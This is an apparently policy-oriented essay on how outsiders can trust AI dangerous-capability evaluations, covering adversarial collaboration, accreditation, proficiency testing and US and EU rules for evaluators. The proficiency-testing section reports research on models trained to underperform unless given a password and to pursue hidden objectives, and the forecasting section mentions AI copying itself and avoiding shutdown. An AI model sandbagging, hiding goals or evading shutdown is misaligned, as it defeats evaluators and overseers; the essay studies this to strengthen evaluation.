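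Few organisations have enough access to a model to replicate an evaluation. The terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get written approval before publishing results from unreleased models. A developer is also unlikely to give a competitor an unreleased model. Government institutes are better placed to test models before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British institutes both tested o1 before its release in December 2024.

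Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders to repeat, even with access. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts to review the work rather than repeat it, because few organisations beyond the major developers have the necessary equipment and skill. The reviewers' advice led to changes. But competing developers do have the equipment and skill, and they could have repeated the experiment without OpenAI's permission once the weights were public.

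## Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design one study together, so they agree beforehand on what it will test. Rivals who test Heron separately and disagree have to work out afterwards whether they tested the same thing. Neither side has to be neutral in a collaboration, because each guards against the other's bias. A critic who thinks Heron is dangerous will object to tasks that no model could pass, and Heron's developer will object to tasks that are too easy.

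### The procedure

The best-known instructions come from psychology. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, adapted a protocol that Daniel Kahneman had drafted. With one addition from later projects, neutral laboratories, it works like this:

1. Each side states the claim it defends.
2. The two sides appoint an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter settles disputes and controls the data.
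3. They agree on a test that both accept as fair.
4. Each side writes down which results would change its mind and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter keeps these statements, so nobody can misremember them later.
5. The arbiter runs the test, or neutral laboratories do.
6. Each side may propose one more experiment, because people who dislike a result tend to find flaws in the test that produced it.
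7. Everyone publishes a joint article with the results, the conclusions both sides accept and, if they still disagree, separate comments of a fixed length.

If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened. By contrast, companies could withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report without readers finding out.

The arbiter must be neutral, but either side can reject a candidate it distrusts. Arbiters can also guard against their own bias by analysing the data without knowing which experimental condition is which. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations, including an arbiter who had done this.

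### The conjunction error

Mellers and her co-authors developed their advice while working on a dispute about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most people ranked "feminist bank teller" as a more probable description of her than "bank teller", which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people made this mistake, called the conjunction error, because they judged by how closely Linda resembled each description.

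Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a version of the Linda question that asks how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Hertwig thought some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning both groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" would eliminate the conjunction error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

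Different groups of students estimated the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, so the error appears as a higher average estimate for feminist bank tellers. The experiments also varied how many unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers, each student estimated.

| Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
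| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman on Linda, but a similar question about a man called James produced no error with any wording. The error disappeared with Hertwig's wording in the second experiment and returned in the third. Each man's own experiment therefore gave the result he had predicted, and each could have published a success if they had worked separately. By working together, they found that the fillers mattered, which neither had expected.

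Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error. Kahneman admitted that the second result "came as a complete surprise to me", labelled his new explanation post hoc and suggested ways to test it. They still disagreed about the cause. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found the error for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation.

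### Two theories of consciousness

In a much larger project, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when certain regions, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcast information about it widely. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

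*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a study that supporters of both theories helped design. The supporters agreed on three registered predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. Researchers committed to neither theory were to collect and analyse the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners or implanted electrodes. For the scans, the researchers tuned their methods on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

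| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, as predicted | The front revealed the type of image, but mostly not which way it faced |
| How does the brain maintain an image? | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image, as predicted, but information about the direction it faced did not | The front responded when the image appeared, but not when it disappeared, as the theory had predicted it would |
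| Which regions synchronise? | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back did not appear | The registered measure found no support, but an exploratory one did |

None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the double response the workspace theory predicted. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and published comments from both sides.

IIT's supporters suggested that the missing synchrony might be due to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysts were too lenient about which electrodes to include. The article discloses that the analysts relaxed one inclusion rule and reports similar results without the change. Whoever is right, a side that has lost a test has a strong motive to look for departures from the plan.

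An outsider can also check how neutral the laboratories were. ARC-COGITATE, the project behind the study, lists people's roles on a web page with the same title as the article. Melanie Boly appears there as one of three people representing IIT and as the lead researcher at one of the sites that recorded from electrodes. Other people collected the data at that site, and nothing suggests that she influenced it, but her role is somewhat inconsistent with the article's statement that theory-neutral teams conducted all the research.

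The study also drew criticism from people who supported neither theory. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a reviewer of the article who has a theory of his own, thought the team hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. IIT's supporters replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) argued that nobody could test IIT's fundamental claims even in principle.

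The critics had a point, because the experiment tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theory's supporters could keep its core and change the location it predicts. But the collaboration gave people outside the two sides a dated list of predictions and results to compare with what each side says now. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

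### Forecasts of AI risk

The third case concerns forecasts about AI rather than an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 AI experts worried about the technology and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

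The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates changed so little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters also didn't materially change either side's views.

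The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if such capabilities were found, and the concerned participants would be reassured if they were not. On average, the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 points.

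This crux depends on both groups trusting the evaluator. The sceptics could dismiss a positive finding if they thought METR was inclined towards alarm, and the worried group could dismiss a negative one if they thought METR hadn't tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. Both groups would find it harder to dismiss an evaluation they had helped design.

### A disputed claim about Heron

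There seem to be no published adversarial collaborations on whether an AI model has a dangerous capability. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help with a dispute, but the dispute was in psychology. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a general template for disputes about theory and cites earlier projects in psychology, economics, ecology, law and philosophy. The following design is therefore an untried suggestion.

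Suppose Heron's developer says that Heron can't break into company networks, and a security researcher says that it can.

1. **Claim.** They agree that "break into" means taking full control of a defended network without human help, using at most 100 million tokens.
2. **Arbiter.** They choose a university laboratory that neither has paid. Calder Labs wouldn't do, because the developer hired it. The developer signs a contract that guarantees access until the end and lets the arbiter publish whatever happens.
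3. **Model.** The developer commits to one version of Heron before it sees any of the critic's tasks.
4. **Tasks.** Each side proposes 30 simulated networks and strikes out ten of the other's, which leaves 40. The arbiter then builds a new version of each, so that neither side has seen the exact tasks.
5. **Elicitation.** Each side's team gets the same access, staff hours and computing budget to tune its own setup on separate practice tasks. The developer knows Heron best but has a reason to hold back, while the critic has every reason to find what Heron can do.
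6. **Threshold and predictions.** They agree that success on eight of the 40 tasks (20%) counts as dangerous. The developer predicts a success rate of 10% and the critic predicts 40%. The developer promises to delay the release if Heron reaches the threshold. The critic promises to say publicly, if it doesn't, that Heron failed a fair test.
7. **Test and report.** The arbiter runs both setups once and publishes both scores, but the verdict depends on the setup that did better in practice. Both teams check the analysis.

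Using the higher of the two final scores would be simpler, but would reward luck, as publishing the best of several model versions does.

With written predictions, readers can calculate how strongly the result favours one side's forecast over the other's. If Heron succeeds on *k* of the 40 tasks, the odds in favour of the critic's forecast change by a factor of:

(0.4 ÷ 0.1)ᵏ × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

Six successes would favour the developer's forecast by about 240 to 1, and 12 would favour the critic's by about 200 to 1. Nine would hardly favour either forecast. These odds are too strong if the tasks resemble one another, because Heron would then tend to pass or fail them together.

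The threshold, not the fit of the forecasts, determines whether Heron counts as dangerous. Exactly eight successes would fit the developer's forecast better, by about 7 to 1, but Heron would still count as dangerous and the developer would have to delay the release.

Intrepid, a consciousness project, already uses a more elaborate version of this comparison. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the project registers every theory's predictions and uses a Bayesian method to compare them. The original laboratories, replication laboratories and the theories' own teams cross-check the analyses.

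### Delay, excuses and the choice of opponents

The Cogitate project took seven years from its first meeting to publication, partly because of the pandemic. An AI developer might release several models in that time. Heron could attempt 40 tasks fairly quickly, but the negotiations might take months. Most researchers in the survey by Isch and colleagues found adversarial collaborations harder than their other projects, often because the two sides argued at length over methods. The developer and the critic could save time by agreeing on a design while testing an older model, then reusing that design with new tasks.

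Either side can also explain away a result it dislikes. About a third of the researchers in the survey said beliefs had changed, but none said the results favoured their opponent. This could be because most of the results were mixed. But the survey reached only people who had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and those who quit earlier may have been even less willing to concede. A written prediction can't make the critic accept Heron's low score, but it lets readers see whether the excuse appeared only after the result.

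Opponents may share a mistaken assumption that neither has reason to challenge. The psychologist Joel Snyder argued that other theories of consciousness could have produced the same predictions as the two that Cogitate tested. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, another Intrepid study, warns that searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that is peripheral to them all. Heron's developer and critic might both assume that simulated networks resemble real ones, or both choose tasks because they are easy to score.

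The collaborators may not be real opponents, either. A developer that wants to advertise a formidable model and a critic who wants to warn the public could both be pleased if Heron looked dangerous. The project would then need a third participant who thinks people exaggerate what AI can do.

Whoever chooses the participants can influence the result. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the AI risk project, helped find the worried experts, and another funder might have found experts who were easier or harder to persuade. If Heron's developer could choose its own critic, it might pick a mild one and then present the agreement as a concession by its opponents. It would be better to let several organisations that have criticised the developer nominate someone, and to publish the names of those who declined.

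## Accrediting evaluators and testing their competence

Few evaluations will have an opponent willing to spend months negotiating the design. Accreditation requires less effort from everyone. An outside body examines an evaluator's competence and impartiality for a stated kind of work, and readers rely on that examination until the next one. People already rely on accredited laboratories to test their drinking water and blood samples.

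### From a standard to peer review

Suppose Calder Labs wants accreditation for its network break-in tests. The usual system works like this:

1. Experts from many countries write a standard, often through ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards.
2. Calder organises its work to meet the standard and applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain.
3. The accreditation body sends assessors, who read Calder's procedures, watch staff run a test and trace finished reports back to the raw data. If Calder passes, the body publishes a certificate listing the tests it covers. Assessors return at least every two years and repeat the full assessment within five.
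4. Accreditation bodies from other countries review the one that assessed Calder, partly by watching its assessors at work. If it passes, they treat its certificates as equivalent to their own.

Outsiders can look up the certificate, but they need to check which kinds of work it covers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want approval of AI evaluators to be limited to specific kinds of work too. An evaluator approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms, for example, shouldn't automatically be allowed to assess an AI's hacking ability.

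### What the ISO standards require

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires that a laboratory not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to impartiality, including its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or reduces each one. The standard doesn't ban financial or personal ties. If Heron's developer provided 60% of Calder's income, Calder could keep the contract and describe its safeguards, such as having someone with no client contact approve the results. Accreditation assessors would judge whether the safeguards were adequate and check that Calder had validated its methods and estimated the uncertainty in its results.

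ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine things like lifts and pressure vessels and often rely on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition defines three types. A Type A body must be independent of everyone with a stake in the item, so it can't have designed, made, sold or owned it. A Type B body is a separate part of an organisation and inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body may have a stake and also sell inspections to others, provided that it separates responsibility for inspection from responsibility for its other work. All three can be accredited, so accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020 doesn't show that a body is independent unless the certificate also specifies Type A.

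ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and records a company uses to manage its AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars certifiers from selling management consultancy and requires them to audit each client every year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on an audit.

| Standard | Rule on ties | What assessors watch |
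| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Find risks to impartiality and reduce them | Laboratory staff running tests |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Type A bodies can have no stake in the item | Inspectors examining an item |
| ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | No management consultancy | Auditors auditing a client |

A management system certificate describes how a company runs itself, so Heron's developer could hold one and still release a model that breaks into company networks. The laboratory standard is the closest fit for dangerous-capability evaluations.

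Confidentiality could obstruct all these inspections, because the assessors would need to read Calder's files on Heron. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Such control could also prevent an accreditation body from inspecting the work, so the contract should name that body as a permitted reader.

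### Scoring a laboratory against a reference

Assessors see how a laboratory works, but a tidy laboratory can still get wrong answers. In proficiency testing, an organiser gives several laboratories the same item to measure and scores each one:

z = (reported value − reference value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable among competent laboratories. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of tasks, the organiser sets the deviation at 3 percentage points, and Calder reports 42%. Calder's score is (42 − 50) ÷ 3, or about −2.7. By convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, and scores of 3 or more in either direction are unsatisfactory. Calder's score falls between these two ranges, so it is questionable, and Calder should look for the cause.

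The result depends on the standard deviation the organiser chooses. With 5 points instead of 3, Calder would have scored −1.6 and passed. A competent laboratory will also score outside the satisfactory range by chance about 4.6% of the time, so over 20 rounds it has a 61% chance of at least one such score.

A biased laboratory could pass every round. Suppose Calder scores −1.5 four times in a row. The organiser combines the scores by dividing their sum by the square root of the number of rounds, which gives −6 ÷ 2, or −3. A combined score that far from zero would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Calder would have passed each round while consistently making models look weaker than they were. The organiser should therefore publish every score with its sign.

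An AI model's results also vary between runs, which *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a group that promotes licensing for AI evaluators, calls non-determinism. If Calder made 100 attempts on a model with a true success rate of 50%, its result would have a standard error of 5 points from chance alone. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 280 attempts. The reference value has to be more precise still. A common guideline is to keep its uncertainty below 0.3 times the deviation, which here would take about 3,100 attempts.

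### What could serve as the reference

A chemist can make a reference sample by adding a known amount of lead to water, but there is no equivalent way to add a known amount of danger to an AI model. Laboratories could instead be compared with the group's typical result, but this could penalise the best of them. Suppose nine laboratories with small budgets report 40%, and a tenth works harder and correctly reports 60%. If the standard deviation is set at 3 points, the tenth laboratory scores +6.7 against the median and fails.

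The organiser could instead hide an ability in a model and see which laboratories find it. For example, it might train a model to exploit flaws in fictional software and measure how often the model succeeds before hiding the ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. A laboratory that tried only ordinary prompts would have reported a low score, but further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password.

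Researchers have already run exercises that resemble proficiency tests. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A proficiency test must therefore give every laboratory the same access, or it will partly measure access instead of skill. In a similar exercise that AISI ran with several partners, the testers couldn't reliably tell which models had been trained to underperform. Even skilled evaluators might do badly on a realistic test, and it would be useful to know this before laws rely on those evaluators.

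A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training, so a good score on one kind of hidden ability wouldn't guarantee a good score on another. Like a back-check, it also wouldn't show that the tasks measure danger. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate institutions to validate the methods, and mention that American nuclear regulators expect computer models of reactor accidents to be compared with experimental data.

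### Tests the laboratory doesn't recognise

A laboratory that knows it is being tested can assign its best staff and behave perfectly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing test cases into routine work where possible, so that evaluators can't tell which cases are simulated. They would leave the testing to organisers that meet ISO/IEC 17043, a standard for the competence and impartiality of proficiency-testing providers.

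In 2012 reporters working with the *BMJ*, a medical journal, tested certifiers by posing as the makers of a new hip implant. A European certifier was prepared to approve the implant, even though the reporters had based its design on one that manufacturers had withdrawn for safety reasons.

An accreditation body could use the same approach to test neutrality directly. It could have two developers send Calder the same reference model under different names, and have one of them hint at a large future contract. Suppose Calder reported a success rate of 42% for the developer that hinted at a contract and 50% for the other, with 400 attempts each. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, and Calder's competence couldn't explain it, because the model was the same. Disguising the model would be hard, because the field has few developers and Calder might notice that a supposedly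 new model was behaving like an old one.

### The PIP breast implants

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant manufacturer, had been using industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than others. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

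PIP had held the necessary European approval throughout. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier that PIP paid, had assessed its quality system since 1997. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. Comparing the amount of approved gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud.

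TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it followed the rules and was also a victim of PIP's deception. The Court of Justice partly supported this, holding that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if there was evidence of a problem. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

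There is little sign that TÜV Rheinland wanted PIP to pass, but its visits weren't designed to catch a manufacturer that lied. AI evaluators who rely on documents and a model supplied by the developer have much the same weakness.

The EU kept private certifiers but changed how they work. In 2013 the European Commission told them to make unannounced visits and test product samples. It also arranged for experts from other countries to join national authorities in assessing the certifiers. A stricter regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, the same arrangement that damaged auditing in Gujarat.

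### Standards for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues write that there are not yet criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. Some firms do sell accredited AI assurance, but accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, not tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is the closest thing to a standard for these tests. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including that people recuse themselves if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company. Staff of METR and Transluce, which are evaluators themselves, helped write it. They know what is practical, but they also have a reason to avoid rules they would struggle to meet.

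SecureBio says it follows AEF-1 and some stricter practices of its own. For example, developers can't redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and it discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These are good rules, but SecureBio decides for itself whether it has kept them, whereas an accreditation body would check its compliance.

In July 2026, the international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES) published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The document is intended for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they have left out. But the document covers only automated tests, and not how to interpret their results. It excludes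 attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people, which together make up much of dangerous-capability evaluation.

Most of its advice would need rewording before assessors could use it. Assessors can easily check "Document each iteration", because Calder either has the log or doesn't, but they could reasonably disagree about whether Calder gave "a clear rationale" for its choice of tasks.

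Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Level 1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for advanced AI in general and want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon.

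Nothing in TÜV Rheinland's certificate for PIP indicated that its checks would miss a deliberate fraud. Readers would at least have known from a "Level 1" label that the auditors had relied on what PIP showed them. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with specialist endorsements. Several of them work for organisations that could gain money or influence from more auditing.

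### European and American rules

In the EU, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer searched and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and good security, but they don't need to be accredited. Without an official list of qualified evaluators, it would be hard to show that a developer was wrong to reject every strict candidate as unqualified.

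The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Under draft rules, it could get access to model weights and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, welcomed the draft.

American lawmakers disagree about whether evaluators should need a licence. The table draws on a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues.

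| Law or bill | Status | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who approves evaluators? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | A state department, for a pilot with up to five |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody specified |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed | No | The state attorney general |
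| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, every six months | CAISI, the federal AI testing centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Yes, every six months | The US Department of Commerce |

California will approve evaluators, but developers will not have to use them. Illinois requires audits but does not require auditors to be approved. Auditors there must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but a developer can apparently decide for itself whether an auditor qualifies. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also let evaluators work without a licence, The Next Web reported in October 2026.

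*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), contains the most detailed licensing plan. An evaluator applying for a license would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. A senior staff member would sign each report to certify that it omits nothing material and that the evaluator has no conflicts of interest. CAISI could order another audit to reproduce the findings.

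Developers would still choose their evaluator from the licensed ones, so a licence would set a minimum standard without removing the reward for leniency above it. Several other features of the draft could also cause trouble:

- Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no reference value for that, and two neutral evaluators could easily disagree.
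- Within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, an evaluator would have to report it. But CAISI would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. An honest correction could therefore cost the evaluator its licence, which is a strong reason not to look for mistakes.
- CAISI would carry out its own evaluations and promote the adoption of AI as well as license evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues think a licensing body shouldn't do evaluations, because of the conflict of interest. Doing some would help its staff stay competent, however.
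- According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft protects evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The Paris court held TÜV Rheinland responsible for negligence, which wouldn't be enough under this rule.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord doesn't require a licence either. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the Accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

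The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for safety controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors. An auditor could start work with nothing to audit against, or could advise on the standards and then assess compliance with them.

The Accord also doesn't define independence, set qualifications for assessors or specify how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai calls "a critical gap". Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, would probably gain audit customers if the Accord required accreditation. The Federal News Network commentary, headlined as a call for "rules for people like me", is by a professional auditor of technology companies. Kalkar and colleagues, who argue that the voluntary approach risks devaluing independent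 evaluation, include people who run AI evaluation organisations.

All of these critics could benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, which is a reason to be careful with their proposed remedies. But anyone can read the Accord and see that the definition is missing.

### Who checks the checkers

Readers who rely on accreditation to trust Calder also need a reason to trust the accreditation body and the foreign bodies that review it. Peer review doesn't remove this problem, because reviewers may be lenient when they expect their peers to review them in turn. Competition between accreditation bodies can make the problem worse, because laboratories can choose the least demanding one. The EU allows only one national accreditation body per country, partly for this reason, but the United States has several.

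Adding layers of checking helps only if each layer can catch problems the others miss. Suppose 20 of every 100 evaluators are biased, and each layer catches half of the biased ones that reach it. Three layers would leave two or three biased evaluators. But if all three layers rely on the same paperwork, the second and third might catch no one new, leaving ten. Another committee reading PIP's documents would probably have approved them too, but a chemist testing one implant could have found the wrong silicone.

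The regress can therefore stop wherever someone compares a result with a fact that doesn't depend on the people in the chain. In AI evaluation, an ability planted in a model could provide such a fact. The organiser of a proficiency test could publish a fingerprint of the reference value before the round and release the value and the model afterwards. Any laboratory that doubted its score could then measure the model again and so check the organiser too.

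Overseers still need protection from the people they oversee. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that Congress created after Enron to inspect American accounting firms. KPMG, one of those firms, had hired people from the board, and some PCAOB employees leaked it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

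An AI oversight body could avoid having such a list by requiring evaluators to submit sealed records of every evaluation before a public random draw decides which to inspect. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body review high-stakes evaluations and credible complaints as well as a random sample. Evaluators could predict which high-stakes evaluations would be reviewed, but they couldn't rewrite records they had already sealed.

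### Does accreditation protect incumbents?

Accreditation can take up a larger share of a small evaluator's income than a large one's. If it cost $200,000 a year in fees and staff time, an evaluator with an income of $20 million would spend 1% of it on accreditation, and one with $1 million would spend 20%. Established evaluators also tend to write the standards, and may base them on the methods they already use. Adan and colleagues cite research that found that AI auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that organisations from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators. Expensive accreditation would make it harder for these organisations to catch up.

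Europe's response to the PIP breast implant scandal shows how much stricter accreditation can reduce the number of evaluators. About 80 bodies could certify medical devices before the scandal, but only around 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect in 2021. Some of the others were probably bad at the job, and the regulation was partly meant to remove them. But manufacturers then faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices by several years. AI has far fewer evaluators, so a similar reduction would be harder to absorb.

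A field without accreditation can still be hard for newcomers to enter, though. Developers can choose evaluators by reputation, and a new evaluator has no easy way to show that it is better. Kalkar and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for small evaluators, joint bids by groups of specialists, and grants for new entrants. Regulators could also separate the proficiency test from the rest of accreditation and let anyone take it. If a three-person team came within 2 points of the reference value and Calder missed it by 8, a developer that still hired Calder would have to explain why.
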